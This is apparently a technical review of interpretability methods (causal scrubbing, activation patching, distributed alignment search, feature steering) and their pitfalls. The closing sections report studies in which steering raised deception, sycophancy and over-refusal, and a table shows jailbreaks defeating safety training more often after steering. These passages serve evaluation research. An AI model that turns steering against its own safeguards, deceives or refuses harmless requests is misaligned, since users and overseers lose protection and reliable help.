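Cancellation can occur only when a model makes errors, because a swap cannot improve a perfect answer. The original loss in the bracket experiment was almost zero, so cancellation could have hidden very little there. The risk is greater for language models, which always make some errors.

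Redwood's researchers used averages because part of a network's output is noise, which can arise when several concepts share the same neurons and interfere with one another. An explanation of why the network usually does well need not reproduce that noise, but comparing individual outputs would penalise the explanation for leaving it out. Critics replied that what looks like noise in one data set may matter in another. The critics' argument is more persuasive for someone editing a model, because the model's users will see individual answers, often to questions unlike those in the test. The Redwood team later began to look at the losses on individual inputs too.

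### Scrubbing as a prediction

One of the method's creators later regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. On this view, it computes one bold prediction of a hypothesis, namely that making all the permitted swaps will leave the average result unchanged. If the result changes, something in the hypothesis is wrong. If it doesn't, that one prediction has come true, but the hypothesis also predicts that any smaller set of permitted swaps will leave the average unchanged.

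This suggests letting an adversary choose the individual swaps. In the table above, an adversary could change the first two inputs and leave the others alone. The loss would then be 0.8 on all four, and the score would fall from 100% to 71%. A milder proposal instead lets the adversary add claims to the hypothesis, after which the program samples at random as before. That would not expose this error, because the component would still contribute 0.2 and 0.8 equally often.

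The milder adversary helps with a different kind of false success. Some networks use a rule of thumb along with other components that suppress it when it doesn't apply. If the data contain only cases where the rule works, the suppressing components only do harm, and a hypothesis that omits them can seem to explain everything. The adversary can add the missing components and show that the score changes. In the bracket experiment, one hypothesis's score rose from 77% to 81% after the researchers made the hypothesis more specific, although the extra swaps should, if anything, have lowered it. The researchers thought this improvement was unjustified and took it as a reason to use adversaries.

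Letting an adversary choose the swap also has a drawback. The worst permitted swap may be very rare, and a hypothesis that is almost right can then look as bad as one that is entirely wrong.

A hypothesis can also pass by ruling out very little. A hypothesis that every part of the network matters permits no swaps that could change anything, so it scores 100%. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis leaves out much of the network. Redwood's researchers experimented with penalizing the size of an explanation, combined with an adversary who tries to add further parts.

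### Explanations that permit the same swaps

Different explanations sometimes permit exactly the same swaps, in which case causal scrubbing must give them the same score. For example, a hypothesis that only describes part of a network as sorting a list will pass whichever sorting method the network uses. Including the intermediate steps as separate nodes helps because a hypothesis that specifies the steps of one sorting method will usually fail if the network uses another.

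More detail doesn't help when two features always occur together in the data. In the bracket network, an explanation that included "equal numbers of each bracket" but not "starts with an opening bracket" scored 88%. The researchers remarked that they could not have known from that score alone that anything was missing. They would have needed sequences with one feature but not the other.

The choice of data also limits what a perfect score means. One of the artificial programs compares 1/*x* with 1/*y* and answers "true" if the first is smaller. The hypothesis that it checks whether *x* is greater than *y* got a perfect score because all the numbers were between 1 and 9. For *x* = 2 and *y* = −1, the program would answer "false" and the hypothesis would predict "true". Causal scrubbing can also run out of suitable inputs. If only one text in the data set has a certain feature, there is no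 other text to swap it with. An experimenter can generate matching texts, but they may not be realistic.

The program also does not swap two inputs that differ even slightly on a continuous feature, such as the proportion of opening brackets, yet the researchers were willing to accept hypotheses that scored well below 100%. Redwood Research calls this inconsistent, and tried a version that allows approximate swaps but did not settle how best to define it. Geiger (2025) gives a general theory that covers causal scrubbing, activation patching, concept erasure and steering, and formally defines degrees of faithfulness.

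Results also depend on how the experimenter removes information. Suppose a network normally uses component M2 but switches to a backup, M3, whenever M2 outputs zero. Setting M2 to zero doesn't change the network's output, so M2 looks irrelevant. Replacing M2's activation with its activation from another input does change the output, so M2 looks important. Both results are correct, because the first experiment tests whether the network can work without M2 and the second tests whether it uses the information M2 provides.

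This sensitivity affects ordinary circuits as well. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a guide to validating interpretability results, cites Miller and colleagues (2024) for the claim that patching scores depend on the ablation method, and adds that they also depend on the prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found the same problem with faithfulness scores. An experimenter can defend an ablation by arguing that it follows from the exact claim under test, but this defense works only if the experimenter fixes the claim, the ablation and the baseline before seeing the scores.

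### Changing two components together

Most published circuits rest on weaker evidence than causal scrubbing provides, because researchers usually patch one component at a time. Several circuits can fit the same patching results, as Asiaee found on GPT-2 Small. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show which explanations a set of patches cannot distinguish, and how those explanations can predict different results when two components are changed at once.

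Suppose component A feeds component B. Let *a* and *b* be their outputs, both 0 in the clean run, and suppose that B normally copies A, so that *b* = *a*. Two explanations of the model's final score *y* are

*y* = *a* + *b*

*y* = *a* + *b* + *a*(*b* − *a*)

| Experiment | *a* | *b* | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A to 2 and let B respond | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Set B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
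| Set A to 2 and hold B at 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Set A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The first two rows are ordinary single patches, and no single patch can distinguish the explanations. Patching B leaves *a* at 0, and patching A leaves *b* equal to *a*, so the extra term is zero either way. More generally, if *b* = *ma* + *c* and the clean value of *a* is *a*₀, the term (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*) is also zero under any single patch.

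The number of invisible terms grows quickly with the size of the circuit. If an explanation can be any cubic polynomial in the outputs of two components, it has ten coefficients, and single patches can determine only seven combinations of them, which leaves 30% free. With five components there are 56 coefficients and single patches determine 16 combinations, which leaves 71.4% free. These figures assume straight-line connections. In similarly idealised cases, only terms of degree five or higher are invisible with a normalisation step between two components, and no polynomial term is invisible with a softmax, the function that attention heads use to distribute their attention.

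In 185 runs on trained networks (GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models), single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic explanations. But in 171 of those runs, the interaction that the connection between the components would tend to hide had a mean square over ten times larger under joint patches than under single patches. A researcher who uses only single patches is therefore likely to have weak evidence about that interaction.

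The direct remedy is to run the missing experiments. Let *Y*(*u*, *v*) be the model's score with A set to *u* and B set to *v*, where 0 now means the clean output. Then

*T* = *Y*(*u*, *v*) − *Y*(*u*, 0) − *Y*(0, *v*) + *Y*(0, 0)

is zero if B's effect is the same after A has changed. In the table it is 0 for the first explanation and 6 for the second.

Kadu and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task, where some heads copy the right name to the output and earlier heads steer them away from the repeated name. In the median run, changing an earlier head altered the copying head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered repeat with 24 new prompts also found small changes. A comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of the unrelated heads' effects were too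 small to separate from numerical error, so the researchers treat the whole result as exploratory.

In this circuit, the single-patch effects mostly carried over. The researchers could not have learned this from the single patches. The cubic model they fitted to those patches predicted *T* with a median error of 7.45 logits, while predicting zero gave an error of 0.010. The experiment held the copying head's output fixed, so it doesn't show whether changing the earlier head would alter that output.

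Causal scrubbing has an advantage here because it replaces many activations at once, so it can test combinations like those in the last two rows of the table. But it tests only the combinations that the hypothesis permits, and averaging the results may hide the disagreements it finds.

### What an editor can expect after a passed test

Suppose the hypothesis about the three-number network has passed on every input, not just on average. An editor wants the network to answer "true" for (1, 2, 9) and plans to replace A's activation with the one from (9, 1, 2). The test supports this edit because scrubbing has already combined activations from A's successful checks with activations from B's failed ones, and the network answered "true". This support depends on the data. If the first two numbers had always been both above 3 or both below it, the test would never have included that combination.

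Few of the edits researchers make are of this kind. Inference-time intervention and ROME both introduce artificial vectors, whereas scrubbing builds all its activations from real inputs, so passing the test gives little reason to expect a particular result from either edit. It doesn't even show that an editor can safely delete a component that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, because D may rely on C's usual output as a constant.

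Passing the test also doesn't show that the components in the explanation are the only place to make the change, or that an edit there will act through the mechanism in the hypothesis. For example, a patch along a learned direction can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

The hypothesis is still useful because it predicts how the edit should change the model's output on each input, including inputs where the output should stay the same. The editor can apply the planned edit on new inputs and compare each output with the prediction.

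## Patching a learned direction

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation that already specifies the component responsible for each step. Often a researcher has a theory of what a network computes but doesn't know where, and the network may spread each value over many neurons that also have other functions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS) for this situation. DAS trains a direction in activation space so that copying the value along it from one run into another produces the answer the theory predicts. Researchers then cite successful copying as evidence for the theory. But the direction was trained to produce those answers, so the success is partly a result of the training.

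### Finding a value that several neurons share

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of two neurons that should answer "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. It computes

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. According to the theory, the network stores the two inputs as separate variables and then combines them. If so, copying the first variable from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the answer to "true".

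Copying the first neuron changes the sum to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is still "false". A researcher who patched only single neurons would therefore reject the theory. But the two neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating the state back, copying the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation makes the sum 1.88 and the answer "true".

DAS learns such a rotation by gradient descent. For a single direction *v* of length 1, the patch is

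*h* new = *h* base + (*v*·*h* source − *v*·*h* base) *v*

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the theory predicts. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether the objects in two pairs are either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS reached 100% for the theory that the network first compares the objects within each pair, and Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca by also learning how many dimensions each variable needs.

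A perfect score may not settle what a variable represents. On a second task, about whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", DAS again reached 100%. But the variable that seemed to represent entailment held the identities of the two words and did not separately record how they were related.

### Changing the answer through an idle part

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a patch can also produce the predicted answer through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Its smallest example takes a number *x*, stores the state (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always *x*. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is 0 for every input, so the output comes entirely from the third.

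Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and copies a direction from a run on 5.

| Direction copied | State after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The first and second together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the patch takes the difference of 4 in the first number and splits it equally between the first two numbers. The second number becomes 2, which never happens on a real input, and this adds 4 to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first number causally disconnected and the second dormant. Copying the third number would produce the same output, so we cannot distinguish the two patches by output alone.

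Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but adds a vector of only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of its activation dimensions are disconnected. To test for the illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part of a learned direction and patch along the rest.

Makelov and colleagues tried this on the Mary-and-John task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to pick the other name. They trained one direction in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then copied the value along each direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. The test sentences had new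 names and a new template.

| Part copied at layer 8 | Fall in the logit difference between the names | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

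Copying the whole MLP activation slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but copying one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this reduction depended on the direction's disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues found an even larger effect with a direction trained on an MLP with random weights. The direction therefore seems to exist because the MLP sits between the heads that send the signal and those that receive it, regardless of what the MLP has learned.

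The residual-stream direction passed the same test, where "disconnected" now means the part of the direction that the main receiving heads do not read. Only the heads known to send the signal write to this direction, which also supports it. DAS can evidently find both sound and misleading directions.

In the second experiment, on facts in GPT-2 XL, patching a learned direction in a single MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This effect vanished when the experimenters removed the direction's disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They also found patch-like interventions that closely imitate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35. These interventions had rewrite scores below 0.001 without their disconnected parts.

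A ROME edit can activate a path the model does not normally use, in almost any middle layer. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. Makelov and colleagues note that this is not a flaw in an edit, because an edit is supposed to change the model.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Nothing stops activations from real inputs from varying along directions that later layers ignore, so a sound direction will often have a disconnected part too. In their demonstration with the three-number network, removing the disconnected part from the third-number direction cuts the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so this sound direction seems to fail the test.

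That calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling it would make the loss larger, but in this example rescaling brings the output back to 5. The misleading direction passes the rescaled test too, because the output depends on only one direction of the state, and every patch direction with any effect leaves that same remainder. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test is good or bad. Makelov and colleagues call the toy network's division into disconnected, dormant and working parts artificial, because rotating the state exchanges their roles. The GPT-2 results are better evidence for the test, because an MLP writes to 768 dimensions and the two learned directions gave very different results.

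Wu and colleagues also argue that an accuracy of 4.2% means the search in the MLP found nothing. The logit difference fell by about 50%, but lowering the model's probability for the right name from just 0.505 to 0.5025 would produce the same fall. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components usually share a signal, so one will seldom reverse the answer by itself, but three with effects of this size would together.

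The objection to the factual experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so success supports only the trivial theory that the model returns whatever answer the source run gave. The experiment still shows that an idle path can change an answer, but it doesn't show that a direction found this way would work for any other fact.

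The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. They would regard a convincing case of the effect as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". Such a case would show what the network can do when patched. Makelov and colleagues want to know what it does without a patch, and the whole-MLP patch is better evidence about that. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes the patch as a successful edit that fails to identify the natural mechanism.

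One remaining alternative is that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, and the patch moves only one of them, so they no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely because the effect also appears with random weights, and because nearly every MLP between the sending and receiving heads would need such a pair.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, gave a general account of how copying part of a state can change the output more than copying all of it. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let *w* be the gradient of the output score, which gives its response to a small change in each number of the state. To first order, which means treating that response as constant, copying the whole state changes the score by *w*·Δ. Copying only the direction *d* changes it by

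(*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ)

If a set of perpendicular directions spans the whole state space, their effects add up to *w*·Δ. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

Suppose the state has two numbers. The score depends only on the first, so *w* = (1, 0), but the input changes both, so Δ = (1, 1).

| Part copied | Change in the state | Change in the score |
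|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Best single direction, (0.92, 0.38) | (1.21, 0.5) | 1.21 |
| The remainder, (−0.38, 0.92) | (−0.21, 0.5) | −0.21 |

The best direction lies halfway between *w* and Δ. Copying along it has a larger effect than copying the whole state because it also picks up the change in the second number and turns part of it into extra movement along the first, not because it isolates the first number more cleanly. Copying the rest of the state as well would undo that extra movement.

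In general, the largest effect of one direction is

½(*w*·Δ + ‖*w*‖‖Δ‖)

When the angle θ between *w* and Δ is less than 90 degrees, patching the best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of patching the whole state. At 90 degrees, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the best direction still has an effect of ½‖*w*‖‖Δ‖. That direction has the same form as Makelov and colleagues' illusion, with Δ as the disconnected part and *w* as the dormant part.

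### Changing only the training objective

The formula gives the size of the available effect, and the training objective determines how much of it a method produces. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer even after the patch has as large an effect as replacing the entire input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters, first at the last state before the output. Copying that whole state has the same effect as replacing the input, so the reference value is known. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. Among the combinations where a direction could significantly exceed the full effect, the median in each model was between 1.6 and 3 times that effect. They then trained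 from the same starting directions with a squared error that targeted the full effect, and the resulting directions' effects differed from it by a median of 3%.

On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change in the state was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, by the formula, patching a single direction can have up to about 3.3 times the effect of patching the whole state. In the thirteen models that don't cap their logits, the angle measured before training predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%.

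Patching a direction could also legitimately have more effect than patching the whole activation. If the source and base inputs differ in two features with opposite effects, patching a direction that isolates one feature should have more effect than patching both. In some grammar tasks, for example, the source and base sentences differ both in the noun and in whether it is singular or plural. Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number, and with cross-entropy the excess was still significant in all 84 combinations of model and task.

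Testing on held-out prompts didn't remove the excess either. With new sentence templates for the two-name version of the Mary-and-John task, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state in all 13 cases tested. New prompts can reveal that a direction fits only the training examples, but this excess comes from a geometry that all the examples share.

The experimenters compared patching the learned direction with patching the whole state at 18,221 sites inside six smaller models. A site is one region of a sentence at one layer. Patching the direction had significantly more effect at 16,489 sites. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the full effect. Wang and Veitch's trained edits had likewise worked at randomly chosen attention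 heads.

Much of the excess over whole-state patching inside the network came from changes in attention. Patching a learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched word, even when copying the word's whole state barely changes their attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention patterns at their base-run values, 58% of the summed excess disappeared.

The choice of target also mattered. Training with squared error to match the full effect of the input produced an effect that exceeded that of whole-state patching by about as much as cross-entropy did. With the same loss, training to match the effect of the whole state at that site produced an effect close to that of whole-state patching. The comparison shows that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on the objective. The close match is not evidence that the direction is the right one, because training selected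 the direction to produce that match.

### Rereading a benchmark

CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark, ranks methods for locating grammatical information by how strongly their patches change a model's answers. Across the published model sizes, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as much as whole-state patching, a baseline in the benchmark. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that DAS found better locations.

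Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and compared the two methods at the regions where DAS scored best. DAS's entire lead came from the amount by which it outscored whole-state patching at those regions. They also found that the released code swapped the positions of the base and source words, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, simpler methods such as a difference of averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching on those tasks. DAS still outscored whole-state patching on all 19, at each of the five model sizes they tested.

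CausalGym's own control, which subtracts each method's score on a version of the task with arbitrary labels, supports the same conclusion. After this subtraction, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task at only two of nine model sizes, both very small. This reinterpretation changes what the ranking means, but it leaves some of the benchmark's findings intact. For example, CausalGym's account of how information about a word such as "no" moves through Pythia-1b still agrees with the whole-state results.

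A learned direction may also score above the reference by chance. An earlier study of sentiment reported a direction that scored 109.8% at a site where whole-state patching must score exactly 100%. In the new run, it scored 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85% to 137.4%. Because that interval includes 100%, the direction's true score may be no higher than the reference.

### A reference for learned effects

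Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction.

1. Measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same site, with a confidence interval. Inside the network, also measure what the site adds when the experimenter copies it together with one other region of the same layer. The reference is whichever of the two is larger on the training pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
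3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per test pair. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-0.5B on reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", where the patch should reverse the model's judgment of the film. An effect of 1 means the patch has the same effect as replacing the whole input.

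| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Last state before the output | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Someone who saw only the learned effects would rank "cherished" at layer 10 well above "sweet" at layer 2. Whole-state patching reverses that order.

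The ratio measures the size of an effect and cannot identify the mechanism. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), although other evidence supports the direction. The misleading direction in their three-number network has the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. A low reference is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the check cannot detect effects that the network produces only through three or more regions together, or through the earlier words of a region.

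The first-order argument also ignores how the gradient changes as the state moves, which matters little at the last state before the output but more elsewhere. At 4,894 of the 18,221 sites inside the network, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. Gemma-2-9B, which compresses large logits, exceeded that maximum in 47 of 71 tasks even at the last state, but in none after the experimenters removed the compression. The three steps avoid this problem because they compare measured effects. But the parts are only guaranteed to add up to the whole when the directions are perpendicular, so they may not for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The experiments also tested only patching in base models, and their numbers do not apply to steering or ablation.

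### Maps that can fit any theory

DAS looks for a variable only along straight directions, though causal abstraction, the theory behind it, doesn't require this. Under that theory, an algorithm describes a network if some map pairs their internal states so that matching interventions have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

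Two of the assumptions suggest why. The first is that different inputs produce different hidden states, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from its hidden state and compute the value the theory assigns to each variable. The second is that each possible answer has some hidden state that produces it, so after a swap the map can return a state that produces the answer the theory predicts. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

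Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose weights were random. Their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary-and-John task, which those models cannot do. The maps also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task either. When Sutter and colleagues repeated Geiger and colleagues' experiment on pairs of objects, nonlinear maps reached over 80% accuracy in random networks. In the original study, the first layer was easier to match than later ones, but this pattern disappeared with more powerful maps.

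The proof does not work if the map must be linear, but a linear search can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly, and growing evidence suggests that networks store some concepts this way. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In one result, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on, so the complexity a map needs may be a clue to what the network has learned.

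Linearity is not enough either, since Tanyel and Ayvaz got their excess from a single linear direction. They suggest also requiring that the network itself produce the effect at that site, which would rule out the excess. It remains open how to build this condition into the theory of causal abstraction and which published results would meet it.

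## Adjusting features to reduce social bias

Distributed alignment search trains a direction to fit an existing theory, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds directions, called features, that researchers name afterwards. In 2024 Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked some of the names by steering. For example, when the researchers amplified a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge.

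Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering on benchmarks that had not been used to find or name the features, because a few vivid examples cannot show whether steering features is a reliable way to change a model.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers chose 29 features, most with names related to social bias or politics, such as "gender bias awareness" and "pro-life, anti-abortion". They added each feature's direction to the residual stream, multiplied by a steering factor between −20 and 20. They measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers nine kinds of social bias, and with questions about abortion and immigration.

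For all 29 features, the model's ability stayed fairly stable at steering factors between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that range. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example in which the model had to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered versions with "he" and "she". With the "gender bias awareness" feature at 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment about the history of the profession. At 12, it ignored the task and talked about men in elementary teaching.

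Within the usable range, some features had the effects their names suggest. Raising the "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, and the feature didn't seem to activate on texts about immigration. A feature named for immigrants taking jobs from native workers increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. "Gender bias awareness" increased the age bias score by 13% and the gender bias score by 10%, the latter perhaps because the model brought up gender more often.

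Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower bias in all nine categories. At a factor of 5, the second feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. Luck is unlikely to explain a fall in so many categories. The sizes of the reductions are less certain, because the researchers chose these two features after seeing the scores for all 29 and sampled only ten answers per question. They also reported no comparison with random control directions. Their list includes another impartiality feature and another balance feature, but they don't claim that either of those lowers bias broadly.

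Anthropic acknowledged that multiple-choice questions capture little of how a model behaves in use, and that 29 features are a tiny sample. The steering applied to the user's question as well as the answer, so it may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

### How a bias score can fall

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer stereotypes. In 2025, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. The aggregate score didn't show this difference.

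Suppose a model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 20 answers that go against the stereotype, and 50 unrelated ones. If the bias score is the percentage of stereotyped answers after excluding the unrelated ones, it is 60%. If steering then turns 10 of the unrelated answers into answers against the stereotype, the score falls to 50%, even though the model still gives 30 stereotyped answers.

A similar doubt applies to the "neutrality" feature. Many BBQ questions leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right reply is that one can't tell. Steering towards neutrality could lower the bias score by making the model give this reply more often, even when the text contains the answer. This would fit the slight fall in BBQ accuracy that Anthropic found, though it didn't test this explanation. The explanation fits the "multiple perspectives" feature less well, since accuracy stayed steady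 when that feature was steered.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Anthropic's main lesson was that a feature's effect on the output may not match the contexts that activate it, which researchers had used to identify the features. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Suppose a model's state always holds the same number twice, (*x*, *x*), and only the second copy affects the output. The first copy correlates perfectly with the output, so a score based on correlation would select it, but changing it does nothing. Adding ordinary prompts would not reveal the mistake, because the two copies never differ.

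Researchers who can see inside the model can instead use the first-order estimate that Tanyel and Ayvaz applied to patches, *w*·Δ, and average it over prompts. Guo and colleagues compared this gradient-based prediction with one from a linear probe by removing single features from four models. When removal had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17–35%. The probe's figures are below 50% partly because it read only the last token, where many of the features were inactive, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

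In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a standard selection method ranked first barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. When they steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect usually differed from the one predicted from gradients by more than half.

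Even a feature with a real effect may not have the same effect in every context. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features, each in many contexts, and found that few changed the output in a consistent direction. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared whole autoencoders and found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how interpretable their features were and how much steering improved when researchers selected the best features.

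A feature's activations and its effect can agree with each other even when its name is wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that an automated system had named "references to coffee". It also activates on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". When they turned the feature down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" where it had previously written "coffin". Someone who relied on the name would not have expected the feature to activate on "coffin" or to affect the model's use of that word.

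Other features had stranger effects. Slightly turning up a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the answer became tennis only at a higher setting. Steering with a pigeon feature made the model give the American robin as an example of a bird. Ronge and colleagues looked for failures and tested each one on a few short texts, so their examples do not show how often steering fails.

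They also criticise Anthropic's usable range because a feature that does nothing would also leave MMLU scores intact. This criticism is partly addressed by the changes in bias scores and political answers, since at least some features had substantial effects within the range.

### Measuring side effects

A more serious problem with the range is that it rests on two tests of knowledge. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models towards one goal at a time, such as less bias or fewer invented facts, and measured what happened on the benchmarks for everything else. They used 17 data sets in all and summarised the unintended changes as

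entanglement = √[(1/*N*) Σ (score after − score before)²]

where *N* is the number of data sets outside the target. Because the changes are squared, a gain on one test cannot cancel a loss on another.

Reasoning scores barely moved, with entanglement below 2%. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and in moral and political judgments. In an extreme case, a social behaviour score worsened by 76%. Steering the models away from inventing facts moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these changes.

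A fixed set of benchmarks can also miss effects that nobody thought to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates hypotheses about how an intervention has changed a model's behaviour, then tests them. In one model it found promotional content, occasional hate speech and more willingness to use deception. None of these had a significant effect on a benchmark that measures only the probability of a one-token answer.

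In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity into three kinds. General specificity means that steering leaves fluency and unrelated abilities intact. Control specificity means that it preserves behaviour closely related to the target. Robust specificity means that it still preserves this related behaviour under a distribution shift.

Their case study is over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to preserve is refusing harmful requests. For the shift, they added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tried five steering methods on four models. The table gives results for three of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with changes in percentage points. The last method removes the part of the steering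 direction that overlaps with the direction for justified refusals.

| Measure | Before steering | Difference of averages | Linear probe | Partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests that look harmful | 84% | +8 | +10 | +9 |
| MMLU accuracy | 55% | −7 | 0 | −1 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 97% | −4 | −10 | −3 |
| Safety on harmful requests with jailbreaks | 55% | −28 | −30 | −25 |

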